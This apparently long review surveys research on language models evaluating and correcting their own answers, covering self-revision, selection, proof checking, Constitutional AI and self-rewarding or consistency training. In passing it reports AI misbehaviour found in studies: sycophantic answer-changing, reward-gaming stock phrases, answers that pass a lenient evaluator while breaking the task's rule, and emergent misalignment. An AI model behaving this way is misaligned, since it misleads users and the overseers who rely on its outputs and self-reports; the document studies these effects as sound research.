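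To test whether the model uses this signal, Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer, which left the model almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. But the model doesn't depend on the signal at the line break. Removing only the activations there had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

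Probes could also predict the verdict from some later positions in the prompt, but restoring the activations there did nothing to recover it, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The same caution applies to the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, because it has not been tested with an intervention, whereas Tsui's conversational-role direction has.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same pattern in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and in a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on this signal when they stop to recheck a step, but neither model they tested was a reasoning model.

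## Trials of self-critique, revision and selection

A system can use its evaluator's verdicts to discard rejected answers, choose one of several, or ask the generator to revise. Whether the final answers improve depends on how often the generator was right to begin with and which mistakes the evaluator makes.

### Discarding rejected answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. As an evaluator, it accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 54. If it also accepts 20% of the 40 wrong answers, 8 wrong ones pass, and 54 of the 62 accepted answers (87%) are right. If it accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 24 pass, and only 54 of 78 (69%) are right. In general,

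share of accepted answers that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the generator's accuracy, a is the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a and f are equal, filtering does not improve accuracy.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over p the verifier gain. In the example, it is 27 percentage points when 20% of the wrong answers pass and 9 points when 60% do. They tested the measure on 144 pairs of generators and evaluators, giving the generator up to ten attempts to produce an answer the evaluator accepted. The more attempts they allowed, the more closely verifier gain predicted the actual improvement. If the generator doesn't try again after a rejection, the question goes unanswered. The stricter evaluator in the example rejects 38 answers, 6 of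 them right.

### Revising answers

Revision can lower accuracy, because a model that reconsiders its answers may spoil right ones as well as repair wrong ones. If b is the share of right answers it spoils and c the share of wrong answers it repairs, then

accuracy after revision = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c

If a model starts with 80% of its answers right, then spoils 10% of the right ones and repairs 30% of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Accuracy falls even though the repair rate is three times the spoiling rate, because the model had four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair. Revision helps only if the repair rate divided by the spoiling rate is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy. That threshold is 1 for a model with 50% accuracy and 19 for a model with 95%, so more accurate models need much better judgement to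 benefit.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds by treating b and c as constant. Accuracy then approaches c/(b + c), which is 75% in the example, whether the model starts at 80% or 50%.

The formula comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, who measured both rates in 11 models. These are four of their results on school maths problems:

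| Model | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 95.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it was the only one of the four models to lose accuracy. It corrected wrong answers at about seven times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, but that ratio had to be almost 15 to avoid a loss.

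The revision prompt in these trials only repeated the question, so some repairs may have come from a luckier second attempt rather than from judging the first. Yang and colleagues also tried other prompts on Llama-3-8B. Across three sets of questions, a prompt to look for errors raised the repair rate from 29% to 49%, but also raised the spoiling rate from 9% to 32%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both. The wording mostly changed how readily the model abandoned its answers, not how well it picked which ones to abandon.

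### Early trials

Much of the early interest in self-critique came from the hope that models could help people check work that is hard to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise a text, assess whether a summary had flaws and describe those flaws. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

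The models seemed to detect flaws that they didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers, then chose between them either by the model's probability that an answer was flawed or by the severity of its written critiques. Choosing by probability gave better summaries, even though people had first removed the invalid critiques. It also worked better on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must make every clause of a logical formula true. Choosing by critique worked better on addition and on a reading test called RACE. The result on summaries may have arisen because the model had learned to associate certain writing styles with poor work, and so had no specific flaw to describe.

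Large models also improved their summaries by revising them, while small models gained little or nothing. Even for large models, writing eight new answers and choosing the best worked about as well as revising using selected critiques.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can produce false claims that they identify as false when asked about them separately. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. In a new session, it answered that 13 does not divide 9677. The study used 1,500 questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. In new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

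One possible explanation is that both models began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No", before doing any working, and then wrote reasoning to fit. But the study has no matching test in the original conversation, so it does not show how much the new session helped. Checking one factor is also much easier than deciding whether a number is prime. Every claim the models had to check was false, so a model inclined to say "no" would have done well.

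Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues tested revision in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model's attempt to correct its answer without outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again based on the review. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. None of the four models improved on its starting accuracy in any test.

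The prompts partly explain the size of these falls. GPT-3.5 was asked to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, and the wrong options in the common-sense test often looked plausible. GPT-4 Turbo was given a more neutral prompt and lost 2.5 points on that test after one round. But Llama 2 fell from 64.0% to 37.5% even with neutral wording.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of procedure. Huang and colleagues found that in some of these studies, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. That reduces b to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, whereas without it accuracy fell by half.

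Another study had given the model weak instructions for its first attempt and better ones for its revision. The task was to write text that included certain words, and the reported success rate rose from 44% to 67% with revision. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model succeeded 82% of the time on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the wider literature up to May 2024 and found the same faults. It concluded that no major study had fairly shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone, except on unusually suitable tasks. It argued that the hard part is finding errors rather than fixing them, because models generally revised well when given reliable feedback.

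The extra computation is a further problem for claims of success. A model that answers, reviews and answers again runs three times, and could have used those runs to produce three separate answers. Huang and colleagues compared a debate between copies of one model with a simple majority vote, using nine responses for each. On school maths problems, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

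### Picking one answer out of several

A model that can judge its own work should be able to pick a right answer from its own attempts. Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini produced eight solutions to each problem. At least one was right for 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right one for only 36 (41.9%).

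Jain calculates that GPT-5.4-mini achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. This implies that a single solution was right about 35% of the time, and that the model's choices added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting also fell short of perfect selection, because the solutions reached many different answers.

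Other findings in the study are less certain because they rest on few problems or models. A stronger evaluator from another model family improved selection by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one reduced it by 2.3 points (two problems). Jain also reports that the gap was wider for the better generator, but this compares only two models.

Lu and colleagues compared evaluators more broadly, across 21 models and nine kinds of task. Models gained least from filtering their own answers and most from using an evaluator from another family. The more closely a generator's solutions resembled the evaluator's own, the more wrong ones the evaluator accepted. Either shared mistakes or favouritism could explain this, and the study does not separate them. Either way, f rises and more wrong answers pass the filter.

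### When the gap permits self-improvement

If filtering selects answers that are better than a model's usual ones, developers can train the model on them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out three conditions for this to work. The model's answers must vary in quality, or filtering can't improve on them. The model must rate the better answers higher. After training, it must produce answers as good as the selected ones.

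They measure the second condition as

gap = accuracy after selection by the model's verdicts − accuracy before

They call this the generation-verification gap, but like verifier gain, it measures how much the verdicts add, not the difference between skill at judging and skill at producing.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from base models. On factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and selecting among its answers raised this by less than 1 percentage point. Recognising a correct answer seems to have required the same knowledge as producing one.

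Small sudoku puzzles gave a different result. The largest Qwen-2 model solved only 9% of them, but selection added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, although checking a finished sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers. A language model may be unable to reliably check answers that a computer program can check easily.

When Song and colleagues repeatedly selected answers to maths problems and trained models on them, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, and fewer problems had at least one correct answer among many attempts. The models may have been discarding rare correct answers that they could not recognise.

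### Models checking their own proofs

A proof can fail because of one unsupported step, so a bad proof may be harder to reject than a wrong number. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The problems came from recent mathematics competitions, and most asked for a proof. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

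When the three models evaluated all the solutions, they differed mainly in how many errors they caught. GPT-5's published scores imply that it accepted about 94% of the right steps and rejected about 79% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted over 97% of the right steps but rejected only about 44% of the wrong ones. Several weaker models accepted nearly every step.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. GPT-5 had the same difficulty with Gemini's errors, so some of them were probably harder to find, rather than missed because Gemini was lenient towards its own work.

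Pandit and colleagues report that the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. An evaluator that accepts every step would already match the generator's score, so the comparison sets a low bar. If four of a proof's ten steps are wrong, an evaluator that rejects one of them and accepts everything else outscores the generator, but a revision guided by its verdicts would still leave three wrong steps.

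Raising GPT-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 61 to 75 on a measure that balances accuracy on right and wrong steps. For the smaller GPT-oss-20B, taking the majority of up to 16 low-effort verdicts made almost no difference. Voting reduces random variation, but the majority will still miss an error that the model usually misses.

### Review in a separate session

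Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (programs, technical documents and presentation scripts), and five errors were then planted in each. Claude reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

Two of the conditions are controls. A second review in the original session tests whether looking again is enough. A fresh session that also includes the original request tests whether knowing the purpose of the work helps.

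The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its reported faults that matched a planted error. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the fresh session's average advantage divided by the standard deviation of the differences between pieces. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Review | F1, average of runs | Fresh session's advantage in run 1 (d) | p-value, average of runs |
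|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% | – | – |
| Original session, one review | 27.1% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% | 0.72 | 0.004 |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that the fresh session was better than all three alternatives, based on the first run. In the revised version, only the fresh session's advantage over a second review in the original session holds across the runs. The data therefore do not show that a fresh session is better than a single ordinary self-review.

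The revision also excludes one run of ordinary self-reviews. Song found that 92% of the run's recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so they may not have been the model's own output. If that run were included, all three differences would be statistically significant.

The remaining result is harder to interpret because Claude wrote its reviews in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh ones. English may have helped it reason, but the software that scored the reviews compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have put English reviews at a disadvantage.

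Using planted errors could also hide some of the benefit. Claude had not made these mistakes itself, and Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias was usually strongest for work that a model had produced. Even in fresh sessions, the reviews found only 27% of the planted errors. Fewer than a third of the faults they reported matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real.

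### Where self-critique helps

The clearest successes involve information that the model did not have when it wrote its answer. Kamoi and colleagues report broad agreement that models can improve their work with reliable tools, such as software that runs a program. When a program crashes, the model learns something that rereading the code might not have revealed. A good set of tests can also partly replace the answer key used in the early studies, because the model can leave code alone when it passes.

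A web search can bring new information too, but the model could have searched before its first answer. Kamoi and colleagues therefore argue that a fair trial should give the model the search tool from the start. Otherwise, the gain may come from the search rather than the review.

Self-critique also helps when an answer is easy to check in parts. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found the largest gains on SAT problems, a broader class that includes 3-SAT. To check a SAT answer, the model only has to go through the clauses one at a time.

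The next table gives some of their results as the rates used in the revision formula. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems and HLE is a set of expert-level questions, both tested here in multiple-choice versions.

| Model and task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 73% | 93.6% |
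| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 6% | 50% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, HLE | 16.5% | 52% | 19% | 23.5% |

When revising, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed none of its right answers to SAT problems into wrong ones, but it did so with more than a third of its right answers to BBEH questions. How well a model revises can therefore depend on the task. Across BBEH problem types, gains tended to be larger where model judges had rated the answers easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65.

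Accuracy rose on HLE, but with little sign of good judgement. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed over half of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to correct. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so a model that starts at 16.5% could improve just by replacing its answers with random guesses.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as a majority vote. Their results show that revision can help current models without outside feedback, but not that it is the best use of that time.

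Reasoning models do some of this checking before they give an answer, which may leave fewer errors to find in a separate review. Tsui found that these models had little or no self-correction blind spot. Lu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers afterwards.

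A model that backtracks while solving a problem may still be poor at criticising a finished solution. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 to critique their own solutions to AIME problems. The smaller model never produced an informative critique, and the larger one did so in 8.5% of cases. Revision raised their accuracy by only 1.6 and 0.8 points.

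Xu and colleagues then trained the smaller model on 1,730 examples, many of which included critiques a stronger model wrote with knowledge of whether the answer was right. With up to three rounds of self-critique, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. Ordinary training on the same questions, without critiques, raised it only to 57.1%, so practice on the questions alone does not explain the gain.

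## Training on a model's own verdicts, including constitutional feedback

Xu and colleagues used critiques from a stronger model, but developers can also train a model on its own critiques and verdicts, without an answer key. A wrong verdict during self-critique can spoil one answer, but training on a wrong verdict does more damage because it changes the parameters that produce every later answer.

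The best-known method of this kind is Constitutional AI. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used it at Anthropic to train a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. People wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples, and models judged the answers against those principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

### Critique and revision

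Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often went along with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and took it through these steps:

1. **Answer.** The model acts as a generator. When a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. **Critique.** The model acts as an evaluator. Software adds a request to the conversation, based on one of 16 principles chosen at random, to identify ways in which the last response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
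3. **Revision.** The model acts as a generator again and rewrites its answer to remove the harmful content. It now advises against the hacking.
4. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers join the original prompt to the revised answer, leave out the critique, and train a pretrained model on many such pairs.

The model went through the critique and revision steps four times for each of 182,831 prompts, which gave about 731,000 revised answers.

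Two effects described earlier could distort the critique in opposite directions. Because the answer appears in the model's own turn, self-attribution bias could make the critique too mild. But the request is worded as though the answer is harmful, and such wording tends to produce false alarms. The false alarms seem to have been the larger problem. Bai and colleagues found that critiques sampled from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated.

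The revised answers were still generally less harmful. The revision formula from the previous section suggests that this is because most of the first answers to these prompts were harmful, so there were few good ones to spoil. Even an exaggerated critique of a bad answer steers the revision toward a better one. Revision would be riskier on ordinary requests, and Bai and colleagues trained on the helpful model's answers to those without revising them.

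Bai and colleagues also tested whether critiques were necessary by having models revise their answers without first writing a critique. They scored the revisions with a preference model, which had learned to score individual answers from human comparisons between answers. Critiques improved the revisions of small models but made almost no difference to those of large ones. They kept the critiques because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent, although a critique that is inaccurate and barely affects the revision explains little about it.

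Nothing in this phase checks whether a revision is better than the answer it replaces. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones raised the harmlessness score further but lowered the helpfulness score. The training data included revisions from all four rounds, the failed ones as well as the good ones.

### Choosing between two answers

In the next phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained model not trained as a chatbot, receives them as options A and B, along with a principle, such as to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Its verdict is the probability it assigns to each option.

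A new preference model learns from 182,831 of these verdicts on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then uses the preference model's scores as rewards, making the chatbot more likely to write answers that score highly.

The generator and the evaluator are different models in this phase. Both answers come from the same generator, so a bias towards a particular model's work would not favour either one. But the feedback model could still prefer longer answers, a familiar style or whichever option comes first, and its choice could depend on how a principle is worded. Bai and colleagues chose one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, and found that this made the preference model more robust than using a single principle.

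Random errors in the verdicts do less damage than systematic ones. If the feedback model picks the worse answer at random 20% of the time, the preference model can still learn to score the better answer higher, because the better answer is picked the other 80% of the time. If the feedback model instead tends to pick answers that contain a reassuring phrase, the preference model will learn to reward the phrase.

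Training for too long caused a similar problem. Some models became too harsh, and others added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The phrases could have come from errors in the feedback model's verdicts or from what the preference model learned from them. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help.

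Labels that recorded the feedback model's confidence worked much better than labels that only named a winner. For example, if the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.3 and option B 0.1, with the rest going to other tokens, the two are rescaled to add up to 1. They become 0.75 and 0.25, and the preference model learns to match them.

Reasoning before the verdict made large feedback models more accurate, but it also pushed their probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The chatbot then learned to give more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the formula that preference models usually use, the difference between two answers' scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the first is better. A probability of 99% gives a difference of 4.6, while 60% gives 0.4. The limit therefore keeps the feedback model's choice but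 discards nearly all of its confidence.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished chatbots rated those trained with constitutional feedback as more harmless than those trained on human labels. The comparison was not quite even, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers, but not the people who had labelled the older training data, to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The earlier labellers probably rewarded evasive answers.

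Researchers still use models' verdicts as training rewards. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when reinforcement learning rewards misbehaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplies one of the rewards by applying a constitution. The researchers had judges from other model families repeat four of their main measurements. The judges agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa between 0.88 and 0.99, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But all four measurements evaluate the trained models, so this check did not cover the constitutional verdicts used in training.

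Close agreement between judges would not prove their verdicts right. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) reports that large models' ratings of harmful content matched one another but not those of students or experts.

### Models that recognise harm and still produce it

Constitutional training is useful only if the model applies the principles better when evaluating answers than when generating them.

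*LLM Self Defense* (2023) provided early evidence of such a gap. Researchers collected harmful text that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written and asked the same models to judge it. GPT-3.5 classified harmful and harmless text with 98% accuracy. Llama 2 caught the harmful text equally well, but when it saw the question before the text, it also flagged over 40% of the harmless responses, including one on how to open a spreadsheet. Showing the text first reduced the false alarms.

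A model that writes a hacking guide and then calls it harmful hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, because following a user's request and judging whether the result is harmful are different tasks. In the 7+8 case, by contrast, both prompts were about correctness. Constitutional training uses the verdict to add a standard that the original request left out.

Some harmful behaviour can't be detected in any single answer, however good the evaluator is. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The researchers then looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as expected, and asked 247 people in the UK and the same 23 models which of these associations were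 harmful.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 associations that people considered harmful. All of them linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and ten linked high income with being Jewish. Yet the models' ratings of harm broadly followed people's, with a rank correlation of 0.62, so the models could identify many of the stereotypes they had produced.

Constitutional feedback as Bai and colleagues designed it would probably miss these stereotypes. The model judges one answer or compares two, and a single story about a wealthy Jewish character need not be objectionable. The pattern appears only across thousands of stories. An evaluator could correctly call the association harmful when asked about it and still find nothing to criticise in any individual story.

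The models' ratings also systematically underestimated harm in stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and overestimated it in stereotypes about gender. Le Jeune and colleagues found the same errors in models from different developers, so replacing a model's own verdicts with those of another company's model might not correct them. The human ratings used for comparison are also limited, because people in the UK rated associations that came from stories in ten languages.

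An evaluator can also misjudge how serious a harm is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines models that began to misbehave in many areas after fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data. When these models predicted the harmfulness scores of their own responses, they overestimated the mild cases and underestimated the serious ones. They made the same errors with other models' responses, so leniency towards their own work does not explain the pattern. Any rater who avoids the ends of a scale would make the same errors. Training on such ratings would penalise serious harm too little.

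### Endorsing a value and acting against it

A model may endorse a constitution's general principles without following them. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that six models stated with the actions they chose in various cultural and social settings. It found substantial gaps that varied by value, culture and topic.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) extends this comparison from choices to writing. In 4,941 scenarios, models stated their values, reasoned about the situation and then wrote dialogue for it. The dialogue often did not reflect the stated values, even when the models had explicitly reasoned about those values first.

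Some mismatches between the values a model endorses and what it writes aren't contradictions. A model may endorse both honesty and kindness, then write a character who tells a white lie. Endorsing both values doesn't establish which should win when they conflict, but the model has to choose when it writes the dialogue. Even so, the mismatches show that developers can't confirm that constitutional training has worked by asking the model whether it agrees with the constitution.

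*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* also tested a remedy in which a group of models audited the work at different stages. Auditing and rewriting the finished dialogue improved it more reliably than intervening in the reasoning beforehand. This supports the order of steps in Constitutional AI, where the model writes an answer and then applies a principle to it.

### A model that supplies its own reward

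Constitutional AI keeps the feedback model separate from the chatbot during reinforcement learning. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model fills both roles. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the objective for this kind of training as

v × log p(y | x)

Here x is a request, such as a post to summarise, and y is the model's summary. p(y | x) is the probability the model produces that summary, and v is the score the model gives it as an evaluator. Training to increase this quantity makes a summary more likely when its score is high and has no effect when the score is 0. Pres and colleagues note that the method relies on good answers being easier to verify than to produce.

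When the same model generates and evaluates answers, training the generator can also change the evaluator, because they share parameters. If the evaluator becomes more lenient, rewards will rise even though the answers haven't improved. A separate preference model can also be wrong, but training the generator doesn't alter it.

A model also has more than one signal that could serve as a reward, such as the probability that it would accept an answer and the probability that it would produce it. Rodriguez and colleagues measured the correlation between these two probabilities on fixed sets of candidate answers. It was 0.16 for following detailed instructions and 0.31 for naming members of a category, both with Gemma 2 9B, and 0.34 for writing Python programs with Gemma 4 31B.

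The two signals would therefore often push training in different directions, so a developer who trains on either has to decide which one to trust. Rewarding likely answers would strengthen some that the evaluator rejects, and rewarding approved answers would strengthen some that the generator almost never gives.

### Training for agreement

Another approach is to train the model to give answers and verdicts that agree. Li and colleagues, who introduced the measure of generator-evaluator agreement, also proposed a training method called consistency fine-tuning, which needs no answer key. The model answers a set of questions and judges its answers, and software discards every case in which the answer and verdict disagree. The researchers then train the model on both the answers and the verdicts in the remaining cases. They can repeat the process using data from the newly trained model.

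Li and colleagues report that this training raised Alpaca-30B's agreement with itself from 60% to 93%. However, the training experiments used step-by-step reasoning on the arithmetic tasks, and the untrained model already agreed with itself 65% of the time with that reasoning, so 65% is the fairer baseline.

The table's averages for answers and verdicts are calculated from the published results for the six tasks. The answer scores combine exact measures, such as accuracy in arithmetic, with GPT-4's grades for tasks such as style. As a control, Li and colleagues also trained the model on all of its answers and verdicts.

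| | Agreement, average | Answers, average | Verdicts, average | Agreement, plan arithmetic | Right answers, plan arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 65% | 64 | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| Trained without the filter | 63% | 64 | 81% | 72% | 43% |
| After round 1 | 86% | 76 | 87% | 82% | 63% |
| After round 2 | 93% | 77 | 88% | 97% | 63% |
| After round 3 | 94% | 74 | 88% | 97% | 48% |

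Training without the filter changed very little, so the gains came from selecting cases where the answer and verdict agreed. Li and colleagues suggest that both roles improve when their strengths complement each other, and that otherwise the weaker role mainly learns from the stronger one. On trivia and style, for example, the verdicts improved but the answers were no better than after training without the filter.

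Agreement kept rising after the answers stopped improving. Between the second and third rounds, the share of correct answers in plan arithmetic fell from 63% to 48%, while agreement stayed at 97%. Half the requests in this task asked for a correct answer. With 97% agreement overall, the model must have accepted at least 94% of its answers to those requests, even though only about half of them were correct.

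The model's verdicts in this task were still 96% accurate, even though it appears to have become consistently wrong. A difference between the two prompts could explain both results. The generator was allowed to change only one number in the equation, whereas the evaluator saw only the new equation and judged whether it was correct. If the model changed two numbers, it would break the generator's rule, but the equation could still add up, and the evaluator would be right to accept it. Training for agreement would then reward answers that pass the evaluator's easier test.

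The method was also less reliable on a smaller model. In Alpaca-7B, agreement on the style task rose from 61% to 82% and verdict accuracy from 63% to 75%, but the score for its answers fell from 61 to 60. Li and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's answers and verdicts were initially so poor that even the cases that agreed made weak training data.

### Valid answers that are merely rare

Training for agreement can also teach the wrong lesson when a question has many right answers. If developers push a model's generator probabilities to match its verdicts, the model may learn that a rare but correct answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues avoid this with the ratio from the heart attack example, which compares the probability of an answer after a request for a right one (p_G) and after a request for a wrong one (p_G′). For training, they use its logarithm:

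corrected score = log p_G − log p_G′

They also tried a cheaper version, which replaces p_G′ with the probability of the answer when the model sees no question at all. Take a request to name a noble gas, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability after the question | Probability without the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hydrogen | No | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
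| Oganesson | Yes | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

Hydrogen ranks above oganesson by raw probability because it is a far more common word. The question makes oganesson 1,000 times as likely but hydrogen only ten times as likely, so the ratio ranks oganesson first.

One real request was to turn the sentence "The boots are warm but a little uncomfortable" into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Short, generic emails with too few placeholders had high raw probabilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between raw probability and the verdicts was −0.24. The correction that needs less compute raised it to 0.64 without any training.

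The corrections helped on most tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues write that both versions improved the correlation on every task, but in their results the version that needs less compute lowered it on Python programs, from 0.34 to 0.22.

Their training method, FLORA, takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and teaches the generator to give a higher corrected score to the answer that the evaluator prefers:

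loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the corrected score of the preferred answer, s⁻ is that of the other answer, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and shrinks as s⁺ rises above s⁻. The method also trains on some answers with known labels, and it drops a pair when a label shows that the evaluator's preference would push a right answer down or a wrong one up.

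The table gives the AUROC of the generator's scores as a percentage. Here, AUROC is the chance that a right answer to a prompt scores higher than a wrong one. For FLORA, the table shows the better of the two versions.

| Task and model | Untrained | Consistency fine-tuning | Labels only | FLORA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 58.7 | 74.4 | 85.1 |
| Python, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 94.2 |
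| Python, Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.7 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.5 |

FLORA gave the best result in three of these four settings, but training on the labels alone did better for Qwen on Python. A version of consistency fine-tuning adapted for these tests left Gemma worse on instructions than it was before training. FLORA's results also depend heavily on the choice of correction. The other version of FLORA scored only 60.8 on instructions, well below the untrained model.

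The evaluator's accuracy held steady or improved in the settings tested, so FLORA did not create agreement by making the verdicts worse. But Rodriguez and colleagues measured how models rank fixed sets of answers, and did not show that the models write better ones. Their test on instructions used only 20 prompts, and they worked only with combinations of model and task in which the evaluator was already reasonably good, because the method uses the evaluator to teach the generator.

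### Self-consistency as a general goal

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for many kinds of consistency with one general method. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect faults that appear only when answers are compared. For example, a model that changes its answer to suit the user's opinion may give a plausible reply each time.

They propose a function φ that compares a model's outputs on related inputs and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. For sycophancy, the inputs would be the same question with different user opinions, and the answers should match. For self-evaluation, the inputs would be a question and a request to judge the answer. One version of the training goal is to maximise

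L + λ × average φ

L is an ordinary training objective, such as how well the model reproduces known right answers, and λ sets the weight given to consistency.

A model can be consistent and still wrong. Pres and colleagues accept that φ alone has "trivial solutions", such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They say developers should therefore train for consistency alongside ordinary objectives, which is why the formula includes L.

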